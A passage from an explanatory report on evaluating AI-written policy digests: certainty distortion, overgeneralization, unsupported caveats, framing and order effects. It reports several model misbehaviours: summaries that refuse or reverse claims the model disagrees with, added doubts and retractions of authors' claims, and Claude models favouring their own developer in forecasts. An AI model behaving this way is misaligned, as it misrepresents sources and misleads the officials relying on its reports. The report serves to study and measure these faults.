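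A further experiment used 500 complete abstracts and 800 complete radiology findings sections, which is closer to summarizing a whole document. The five original models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims they kept from the abstracts, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. They changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of sentences in the radiology reports. In this experiment the judge first had to match claims between the two texts, and people have not fully checked how accurately it matches them.

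A model's own beliefs might also affect how it reports a claim. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a finding and the direction or size of the distortion. But *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect when the source flatly contradicts something the model is confident about. The study used 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the models accepted in one version and rejected in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized almost all the documents it agreed with, but only 66.7% of those it disagreed with. Some failures made the claim sound less certain, such as by replacing "confirmed" with "claims". Others were more drastic, including refusals and summaries that reversed the claim.

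When simply asked for a summary, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time on claims about open political, moral and frontier-science questions. When asked to reason step by step first, Claude Sonnet fell to 30.7% on these topics, often because it presented the source as fictional or hypothetical. A policy office should therefore test the prompt it uses, especially on arguments from experts who challenge a widely accepted view.

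### Possible, probable or definite diagnoses

Doctors face a similar problem, because "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark from 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt, each linked to a medical finding. They sorted the expressions into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
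- probable ("likely")
- possible ("may represent")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- not asserted ("rule out", when a doctor wants to check for something)

Three models summarized the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. To keep omission separate from distortion, the researchers first checked whether a finding was still there, and then whether its level of certainty was preserved. They also tested a more careful prompt, which told the models to rely only on the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

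| Result across models and tasks | Basic prompt | Careful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding still mentioned | 33–55% | 37–68% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Of those, turned into a definite statement | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Of those, made less certain | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The models were much worse at keeping these distinctions than at recognizing them. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how much certainty a single expression conveyed, it was right 78.4% of the time. A separate checking step might therefore work better than a longer prompt. Belem and colleagues suggest a filter that rejects rewrites whose certainty has changed, but they did not test one.

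Distortion looks far more common in the benchmark than in complete radiology reports, where the rate was 2 to 5%. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model can't explain the whole gap. A more likely reason is that Belem and colleagues counted every sentence, including many plain descriptions that expressed no uncertainty, while Du and colleagues counted only findings with a listed expression. About a third of those findings were firm negatives such as "no pneumonia" rather than hedges. The models also used greedy decoding, and the program that extracted the expressions was only 82% accurate in a human check. Evaluators of policy digests should report results for hedged claims separately, because an overall rate for a long document full of plain facts will hide distortion in the few sentences that matter.

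### What probability words mean to a model

Sorting words into levels shows that "likely" is stronger than "possible", but not how much stronger. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but usually gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The human average for "possible" is misleading, because some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

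Other studies also found only a partial match. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some probability words but not others. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human values for 115 expressions and also found that models often treat "possible" as more certain than people do. Evaluators could use their table to score words missing from shorter scales.

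Petridis and colleagues also ran a round-trip test. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A small model is therefore a poor choice for converting an expert's words into numbers.

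Putting an expert's numbers into words is risky even when the forecast is clear. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, most of them small, 100 simulated forecasts. For each forecast, the models chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrases when asked again, but the phrases often did not follow the order of the numbers, especially the phrases for certainty. Giving the models the relevant statistics, already calculated, did not fix this. It is safer for a digest to copy an expert's percentage than to put it into words.

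### The US intelligence scale

Intelligence agencies had this problem long before language models. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent discusses an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent thought the analysts had a duty to decide how likely the attack was and find words that conveyed exactly that judgment.

US agencies now have a common scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. When analysts express likelihood in words, it requires them to use one of two sets of terms:

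| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgment. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign election might also give a candidate a 50% chance, but with low confidence. To avoid confusion, ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

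Likelihood and confidence are still related. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, gives an invented example in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but have "low confidence" in that judgment. The paper calls this combination nonsensical, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. It also reports that agencies disagreed about what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence meant, because the directive had never defined them. An evaluator can therefore use the percentages for likelihood, but should record confidence in the expert's own words.

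The ICD 203 percentages may also differ from what an author meant. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that even intelligence analysts rarely consult the scale when they write "likely". Experts outside government have even less reason to follow it. The best solution is to ask authors for a number when they confirm their claims, and use the ICD 203 range only if they don't give one.

### Scoring the blackout digest

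An evaluator can add two columns to the claim list, one for likelihood and one for confidence, and fill them in for both the source and the digest. If both versions of a claim fall on the scale, the score is the number of steps between them. A claim missing from the digest counts as a loss of coverage and gets no certainty score.

| Source claim | Likelihood in the source | In the digest | Result |
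|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: 10 to 20% chance of a blackout | Very unlikely | "could" | Number lost |
| Expert A: licensing would probably lower the risk | Likely | "would" | Upward shift |
| Expert B: below 2% chance of a blackout | Almost no chance | Missing | Coverage loss |
| Expert B: licensing might slow defenders more | No fixed range | "some disagree" | Coverage loss |
| Both: the public evidence is thin | None, as this is about confidence | Missing | Coverage loss, and no sign of low confidence |

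The change from "would probably" to "would" is easy to score as an upward shift of at least two steps. "Probably" means 55 to 80% on the ICD 203 scale, while an unqualified "would" presents the effect as a fact, beyond even "almost certain". An older CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, suggests that policy readers would notice the change, since they put "probably" at 70% and "will" at 100%.

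The change from "10 to 20%" to "could" is harder to score because "could" has no place on the scale. The word means only that a blackout is not impossible, which is true at 1% and at 60%. A judge asked which text sounds more confident might pick the source, since it gives a precise figure, and record a downward shift. But a reader who takes "could" to mean something like "possible" might form a higher estimate than Expert A's. The evaluator should therefore record the lost number separately and ask a few readers what probability each version suggests.

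The scale also misses changes to the claim itself. If the digest had kept "10 to 20%" but dropped "within five years", or added a doubt that neither expert expressed, the likelihood column would show no error.

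## Overgeneralized findings and unsupported caveats

A summary that repeats an expert's probability exactly can still overgeneralize by applying a finding to a wider group, time or setting than the source does, which makes the expert seem to claim too much. It might also add caveats or doubts that the source doesn't support, which makes the expert seem to claim too little. In some models, both errors became more common when researchers asked for accuracy.

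### Three kinds of broad claim

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for overgeneralization in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts from medical and general science journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. Two coders checked the conclusions of every source and summary for three kinds of broad claim, which the table illustrates with invented findings from a cybersecurity drill.

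| Kind of claim | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: describes a whole category, without a quantifier such as "most" or "75%" | "Operators at 9 of the 12 utilities missed the intrusion" | "Operators miss intrusions" |
| Present tense: extends a past result to the present | "The filter did not block the attack" | "The filter does not block the attack" |
| Action-guiding: turns a description into advice | "Utilities that isolated their control systems recovered faster" | "Utilities should isolate their control systems" |

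A text with at least one such claim counted as generalized. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The three kinds differ in harm and frequency. Changing "did not" to "does not" often matters little, but advice that an expert never gave could mislead an official about what the expert wants. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts, it introduced a generic in 25.5% of its summaries, a present-tense claim in 20.5%, and advice in only 2.5%. An evaluator of policy digests should therefore report the three rates separately.

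Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary made broader claims than its source, not whether the evidence justified those claims. This suits a digest, which should report what the source claims, but the result depends on which part of the source the evaluator uses. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. If policy reports follow the same pattern, a digest could match the executive summary and still overstate the full report. Evaluators should therefore draw the claim list from the full text.

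### How often the models overgeneralized

The clearest results come from 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one when the model was simply asked for a summary, and when it was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
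| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. Those figures are increases over the original abstracts, 20 of which made broad claims, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries and 93 of LLaMA's. A single broad sentence is enough for a summary to count, so the percentages do not show how much of each summary was wrong.

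Almost all the errors were overgeneralizations. After the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3. In a typical case, an abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

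People can also exaggerate when they summarize research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared three of the models with human experts. They used 100 full medical articles that specialists had already summarized for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of overgeneralizing were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups. If a share p of summaries contain a broad claim, the odds are

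p ÷ (1 − p)

If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad claim, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the models, which corresponds to a share of 1.21 ÷ 2.21, or 55%. The models' summaries would then be 2.7 times as likely to contain a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is accurate only for the odds. The ratio of odds is close to the ratio of shares when an event is rare, but broad claims were not rare here.

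The gap is still large. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so such articles can be shortened without broadening their conclusions. But specialists wrote the Journal Watch summaries for other specialists, and a press office might have done worse.

### Why asking for accuracy might backfire

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely by model. DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A prompt telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

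Nobody knows why this happened. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to how people think of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test this explanation. The effect may depend on the exact wording or on what researchers measure. When Belem and colleagues told models not to hallucinate, certainty distortion went down.

An office therefore can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt is harmless. The phrase may not do harm with the model the office uses now, though, since the newest models in this study date from early 2025.

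### Evidence from 2026 models

The closest tests on 2026 models involve different tasks, so they do not replicate the 2025 study. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined seven systems that search for documents and write a long report with citations. By "smoothing", they mean drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. Their program measures it in four steps:

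1. Extract the report's main conclusions.
2. Have one model search the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another search for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. Group the evidence by topic, so that findings about the same point are side by side.
4. Have an LLM judge score each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means material overstatement.

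On the largest set of questions, the shares of conclusions scoring 3 or more were:

| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |
| DR Tulu | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| QUEST | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |

No system scored below 22% on any of the four sets of questions. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT systems, which gave the program more places to find contrary evidence. But that may not explain Gemini's poor result, because reports by the same system did not score noticeably worse when they cited more documents.

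This test is closer to summarizing several disagreeing experts than summarizing a single abstract is. A conclusion can score badly because the system ignored contrary evidence in a document it cited. Sometimes a system had opened few of the pages it cited, and Luna opened only 19%.

The ranking also differs from the 2025 ranking. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the Claude models' summaries were closest to their sources, and recommended those models for summarizing science, along with older models such as GPT-3.5. In the 2026 test, the two GPT systems overstated about half as many conclusions as the two Claude models. The tasks are too different to show that the developers' relative accuracy has changed, but an office shouldn't choose a model based on last year's ranking.

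A narrower task produced far fewer of these errors. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 645 claims. An LLM judge found that 9 of these claims applied to a wider population than the quotation did, and 40 strengthened a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". No model widened the population in more than 12 claims.

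The more common fault was adding a detail that the quotation didn't contain, which affected 347 of Opus 5's claims. For 316 of them, a further search found support for the detail elsewhere in the sections the model had read. The rates of overgeneralization may be low partly because the guidelines already give general advice in the present tense, which leaves a model less room to broaden them. The judge also gave each faulty claim only one label, so a claim with both an added detail and a wider population counted under only one of them.

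### How readers understand generic claims

A generic claim such as "operators miss intrusions" could mean that some, most or all operators miss them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how different readers interpret such claims. The researchers wrote three versions of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The versions were rated on five-point scales by 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

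Readers thought the generics applied more widely than the past-tense claims, by 0.36 points, and the hedged claims, by 0.30 points. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower on how widely they apply, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A researcher may therefore intend a generic more narrowly than a reader outside the field understands it.

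Policy staff are often well educated but work outside the field they are reading about. The most similar group in the study, which included humanities scholars, did not differ significantly from laypeople, but it was too small to support much of a conclusion about policy staff.

The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and its explanations called such wording direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests", as people did. These survey answers show a tendency in ChatGPT-5's output but don't prove that it writes digests the same way.

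Readers rated past-tense findings slightly more credible than generics. This supports Peters and Chin-Yee's suggestion that developers automatically instruct models to report results in the past tense. The past tense doesn't help with a forecast such as "10 to 20% within five years". The digest should keep the forecast's time limit and attribute the estimate to whoever made it.

### When models add doubts of their own

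Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, studied the opposite error. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had helped write them. They asked eight OpenAI models and four from other developers to revise each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". The models received only the paragraph and a note on where it appeared in the paper.

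An LLM judge compared every sentence with the original. It counted three kinds of ungrounded qualification:

- a statement that the results do not establish something, or should not be read in a certain way
- a limitation or alternative explanation that the original does not contain
- a vague restriction such as "in the evaluated settings"

The rate is

100 × sentences with an ungrounded qualification ÷ words in the text

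To test the judge, the researchers inserted sentences of known types into the original paragraphs. The judge caught 97% of the unsupported caveats and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations.

The judge also classified each of the authors' claims as kept, strengthened, softened, retracted or dropped. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or confined it to the tested settings. It counted as retracted if the revision described it as false, unproven, or true only in a narrower form.

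| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, revising for review | Same, polishing only | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.03 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 0.02 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 0.03 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 15% | 0.6% |
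| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 0.06 | 8% | 0.2% |

GPT-6-astra added about one unsupported qualification every 106 words, compared with one every 2,500 words in the originals. The effect disappeared in every model when the request was only to polish the paragraph.

In a later run, Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, without mentioning peer review. It added about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications as when they mentioned peer review, and retracted 6.6% of the claims, compared with 6.2%. Asking it to state each claim "as strongly as the evidence warrants" reduced the retractions to 3.1%. In 2025, a similar request for accuracy had instead made ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek broaden their claims.

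Having a model criticize its own work made the problem worse. When each model listed a paragraph's weaknesses and then revised it once, three recent GPT models retracted 11 to 25% of the claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", and the revision said they did not claim this. An office that asks a model to critique and improve its own digest could easily have the same problem.

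### Were the doubts justified?

Some papers overstated their results, so a model might have been right to retract some claims. Two PhD students checked 58 claims against the full papers. They used revisions in which GPT-6-astra had to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions. Eight of these affected claims that were overstated or contradicted by the results, and another eight affected explanations that the results could not settle. None affected a claim that both students found well supported. The students agreed that 13 of the retractions were warranted and one was unnecessary.

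The students were less impressed by the added caveats. Of 60 ungrounded caveats from three models, they agreed that 36 were redundant (true but not new to a careful reader), 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong.

The check also suggests that the automatic count of retractions is too high. The judge had marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, but only 28 of those also got that label from at least one student. The 7.9% in the table is therefore more useful for comparing models than as an exact rate.

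It is an error for a digest to retract a claim that the source does not retract, even when the retraction is warranted. If a model quietly toned down Expert A's overstatement about licensing, the official would not learn what Expert A argued and might think the two experts disagree less than they do.

Nobody has shown that GPT-6-astra adds unsupported caveats when it summarizes. The study mainly tested revision, with prompts that invited the models to look for weaknesses, so any effect on summaries is an inference. A second task was somewhat closer to writing a brief. The models wrote their own paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results that left out the authors' interpretations, and the prompt did not mention review. GPT-6-astra still added 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in discussion paragraphs, compared with 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5. A plain request for a summary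 might be closer to polishing, in which case the problem could be small.

If models do add unsupported caveats to summaries, readers would probably notice the change in tone. Four PhD students read paragraphs that GPT-6-astra had polished and versions it had revised to address a reviewer's concerns. They rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 in the polished paragraphs and 3.38 in the revised ones, which they also found harder to read. Two AI reviewers, by contrast, lowered their overall scores by 0.82 points out of 10 when the researchers removed only the qualifications from such revisions. A policy office that chooses summaries by AI score could therefore end up favoring those with unnecessary caveats.

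### What an evaluator should vary

Results for one model version don't reliably predict results for the next. The rate of unsupported caveats tripled between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-astra, so an office should repeat its tests whenever the developer changes the model.

The evaluator should test three prompts: the request staff normally type, the same request with an instruction to be accurate, and a version that lists what to preserve, such as "keep each claim's group, place, time limit and degree of certainty, and add no caveats". No study here tested the third prompt, so an office should test it before adopting it.

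Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0 for important work, because the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. But greedy decoding, which amounts to temperature 0, increased certainty distortion in experiments by Belem and colleagues. Both results could be right, since one concerns how widely a claim applies and the other how sure it sounds. The models, tasks and comparison settings also differed, and only 400 of the summaries by Peters and Chin-Yee used temperature 0. Many chat products don't let users change the temperature, in which case the evaluator can run each request several times and report how much the digests vary.

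Two models, three prompts and two temperatures give 12 digests of each document. Changing one factor at a time shows which one caused a difference.

The claim list from the earlier checks needs a column for each claim's scope, meaning the group, place and time it covers. The evaluator should also count every caveat in the digest that no expert made. For example, a digest of the blackout exchange might read, "AI-assisted attacks cause regional blackouts, but it remains unproven that operators can isolate control systems." The first half turns Expert A's five-year forecast into a general fact, and the second half adds a doubt that neither expert raised about Expert B's reason. With a single score for overall caution, this digest might look balanced, because the first error removes uncertainty and the second adds it. The digest also omits the one caveat both experts made, that the public evidence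 is thin.

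## Measuring framing and the balance between sides

A digest can pass the checks for support, certainty and scope and still contain a framing shift, as in these two invented digests of the blackout exchange:

> "Expert A warns that the chance of an AI-assisted regional blackout within five years is 10 to 20%. Expert B claims it is below 2%."

> "Expert B estimates that the chance of an AI-assisted regional blackout within five years is below 2%, because operators can isolate control systems. Expert A fears it is 10 to 20%."

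Both digests report the two estimates correctly. But "warns" suggests that the danger is real, "claims" invites doubt, and "fears" makes an estimate sound like an emotion. The first digest also leaves out Expert B's reason, so the lower figure looks unsupported. In each digest, the expert who comes second seems like an afterthought.

### A measure for each kind of framing

| What can change | How to measure it |
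|---|---|
| Tone | Label the tone positive, neutral or negative in the source and in the digest, and count changes |
| Verbs | For each side, count verbs that lend weight ("warns", "shows"), neutral verbs ("says", "estimates") and verbs that cast doubt ("claims", "fears") |
| Space | Each side's share of the words in the digest, minus its share in the source |
| Reasons | Each side's share of the reasons in the digest, minus its share in the source |
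| Position | Words before a side first appears ÷ all words in the text |

The claim list already records which side each reason supports, so the fourth measure takes little extra work. It is more informative than the word count, because a writer can discuss a view at length just to dismiss it. Statements that both sides accept, such as "the public evidence is thin", should count for neither side.

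The evaluator should label a digest's tone toward each proposal and each expert separately. A digest may sound negative about AI and positive about licensing, and a single label for the whole text would hide that difference. Argument graphs can show that an objection was lost, but they don't capture verbs, tone or order.

### The swap test

One lopsided digest doesn't show what caused the imbalance. The model might favor a position, or it might favor whichever document came first. To separate the two, an evaluator can run the same documents in both orders. Let F be the licensing side's share of the digest when that side comes first, S its share when it comes second, and D its share of the source. Then:

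- **Order effect** = (F − S) ÷ 2
- **Position effect** = (F + S) ÷ 2 − D

In the blackout exchange, Expert A's view takes up 29 words and Expert B's takes up 22, not counting the explanation of control systems, so D is 57%. Expert A came first, and that side got 19 of 22 words in the digest, so F is 86%. Suppose the evaluator puts Expert B first. If Expert A's side still gets 86%, the order effect is zero and the position effect is 29 points. If its share drops to 28%, the order effect is 29 points and the position effect is about zero.

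A position effect still doesn't prove that the model favors licensing, because Expert A's argument may be easier to summarize. To test this, the evaluator can run a second swap that keeps each expert's wording but exchanges the conclusions, so that the text that used to support licensing now opposes it. If the model still treats the same text better, it is responding to how the argument is written.

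A third swap changes only who is speaking. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop and varied the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. The study tested forecasts, but an evaluator could use the same design for summaries by attributing an argument to a university researcher in one version and to an AI company's employee in another.

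Each version needs several runs with differently worded prompts. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages and measured how far each passage leaned toward one side. About 88% of the variation was among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Making the models' word choice less random hardly changed this, so most of that variation came from differences in the prompts.

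The scorer also needs a swap test. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models classified the tone of otherwise identical phrases differently when researchers changed the politician mentioned. A scorer with that flaw could report a slant in a balanced digest.

### How often summaries change the tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) applied the first measure in the table, the framing-change rate, to 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's.

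| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Start favored, reviews | Start favored, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

The rates of about 15% for three models and 34.5% for the fourth apply only to product reviews. In the interviews, which are closer to policy material, every model changed the tone in more than a fifth of its summaries. Most of these changes were from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral. Fewer than 1% of the interview summaries turned a positive source negative or the reverse.

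Some of the changes are probably labeling errors. In one example, GPT-4o-mini labeled a tablet review neutral and its summary negative, though both include praise, complaints and the buyer's decision to return the tablet. The four summarizing models are also old and mostly small, so the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating how current products perform.

More recent evidence suggests that summaries mainly soften the tone. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, summaries were more neutral than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and they stayed neutral for about 95% of neutral articles.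 They toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

The softening was uneven, however. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 41% of articles favorable to Republicans and 23% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the two rates were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, even though the source supported about 88% of summary sentences in both groups.

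Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the articles themselves express support and hostility in different ways. A swap test could check this by exchanging the parties' names in otherwise identical articles. The tone labels were also imperfect. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, they matched human labels 82% of the time for stance toward Republicans and 74% of the time for fear.

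Fear may matter most for arguments about AI risk. The summaries reduced it in only 21% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 12% of those that did not. A summary could therefore make a calm assessment of a risk sound alarmed. Toning down an expert's urgency would also mislead an official, because the urgency may be part of the message. Softening two experts equally would keep the balance between them but could make their disagreement look milder than it is.

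Other studies of news summaries have had different results. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that nine models tended toward centrist framing. But in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models still produced slanted summaries when given equal numbers of left, center and right-leaning articles in random order. Llama 3 models leaned moderately right and the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest Qwen2.5 model moved toward the center-right. Combining several articles may cause problems that don't arise with just one, and summarizing two opposing experts is more like combining articles. An office therefore can't assume that a model that gives single articles a centrist framing will also summarize a debate evenly.

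### Over-reliance on the beginning

The last two columns of the table from Alessa and colleagues show how often a summary drew too heavily on the start of the text. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and used a program to score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part, with 1 meaning identical. They counted a summary as biased toward the start if its score for the first part was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle.

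Between 4 and 8% of the summaries emphasized the opening of the source text. This measure doesn't show whether the emphasis was wrong, because many writers put their main point first. Without human summaries of the same texts for comparison, it is hard to say how many of these summaries were at fault. For an expert exchange, it is better to measure each side's share of the reasons in the summary, once with each side presented first.

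Fixing one kind of framing can make another worse. Alessa and colleagues had Llama 3 8B summarize product reviews by handling each third of the source text separately and giving each about the same space. The summaries became more similar to the source overall, but the share that favored the start of the text rose from 7% to 15%. A prompt telling the model not to omit any part or alter the sentiment raised that share to 23% and barely changed how often the tone shifted. An office that adds an instruction to "be balanced" should therefore repeat all the framing measures.

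The direction of the order effect also depends on the model. In the European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favored those at the end. Putting a preferred witness first would therefore not reliably help them.

### Minority views in large consultations

Governments sometimes ask thousands of people for their opinions and then need a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced a collection called DeliberationBank to test how well models do this. Researchers asked 300 people in the United States about each of 10 public questions, which produced 3,000 written opinions. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view and rated a summary on four qualities:

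- how well it represented that view
- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- how suitable it was for making policy

The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The models' neutrality scores were all within about 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Their representation scores varied more, so a summary can seem neutral to readers and still leave out some of their views.

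For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes got lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When a program picked out the unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

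The two methods mostly found different people. Many who felt they were in the minority had expressed common views, often with doubt, for example that more data was needed on tariffs. The program instead found rare arguments, including one that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Both kinds of opinion could matter in a policy dispute, since an expert can differ from colleagues by being less certain or by having a different reason.

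The gaps are small, and the trained scorer's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though the best general-purpose model in the comparison reached just 0.20 or so. Unlike in the parliamentary debates, the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, perhaps because many participants made similar points. The opinions were also short and came from the public, so the results don't show how models treat one expert who dissents with a detailed argument.

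### When equal space would distort

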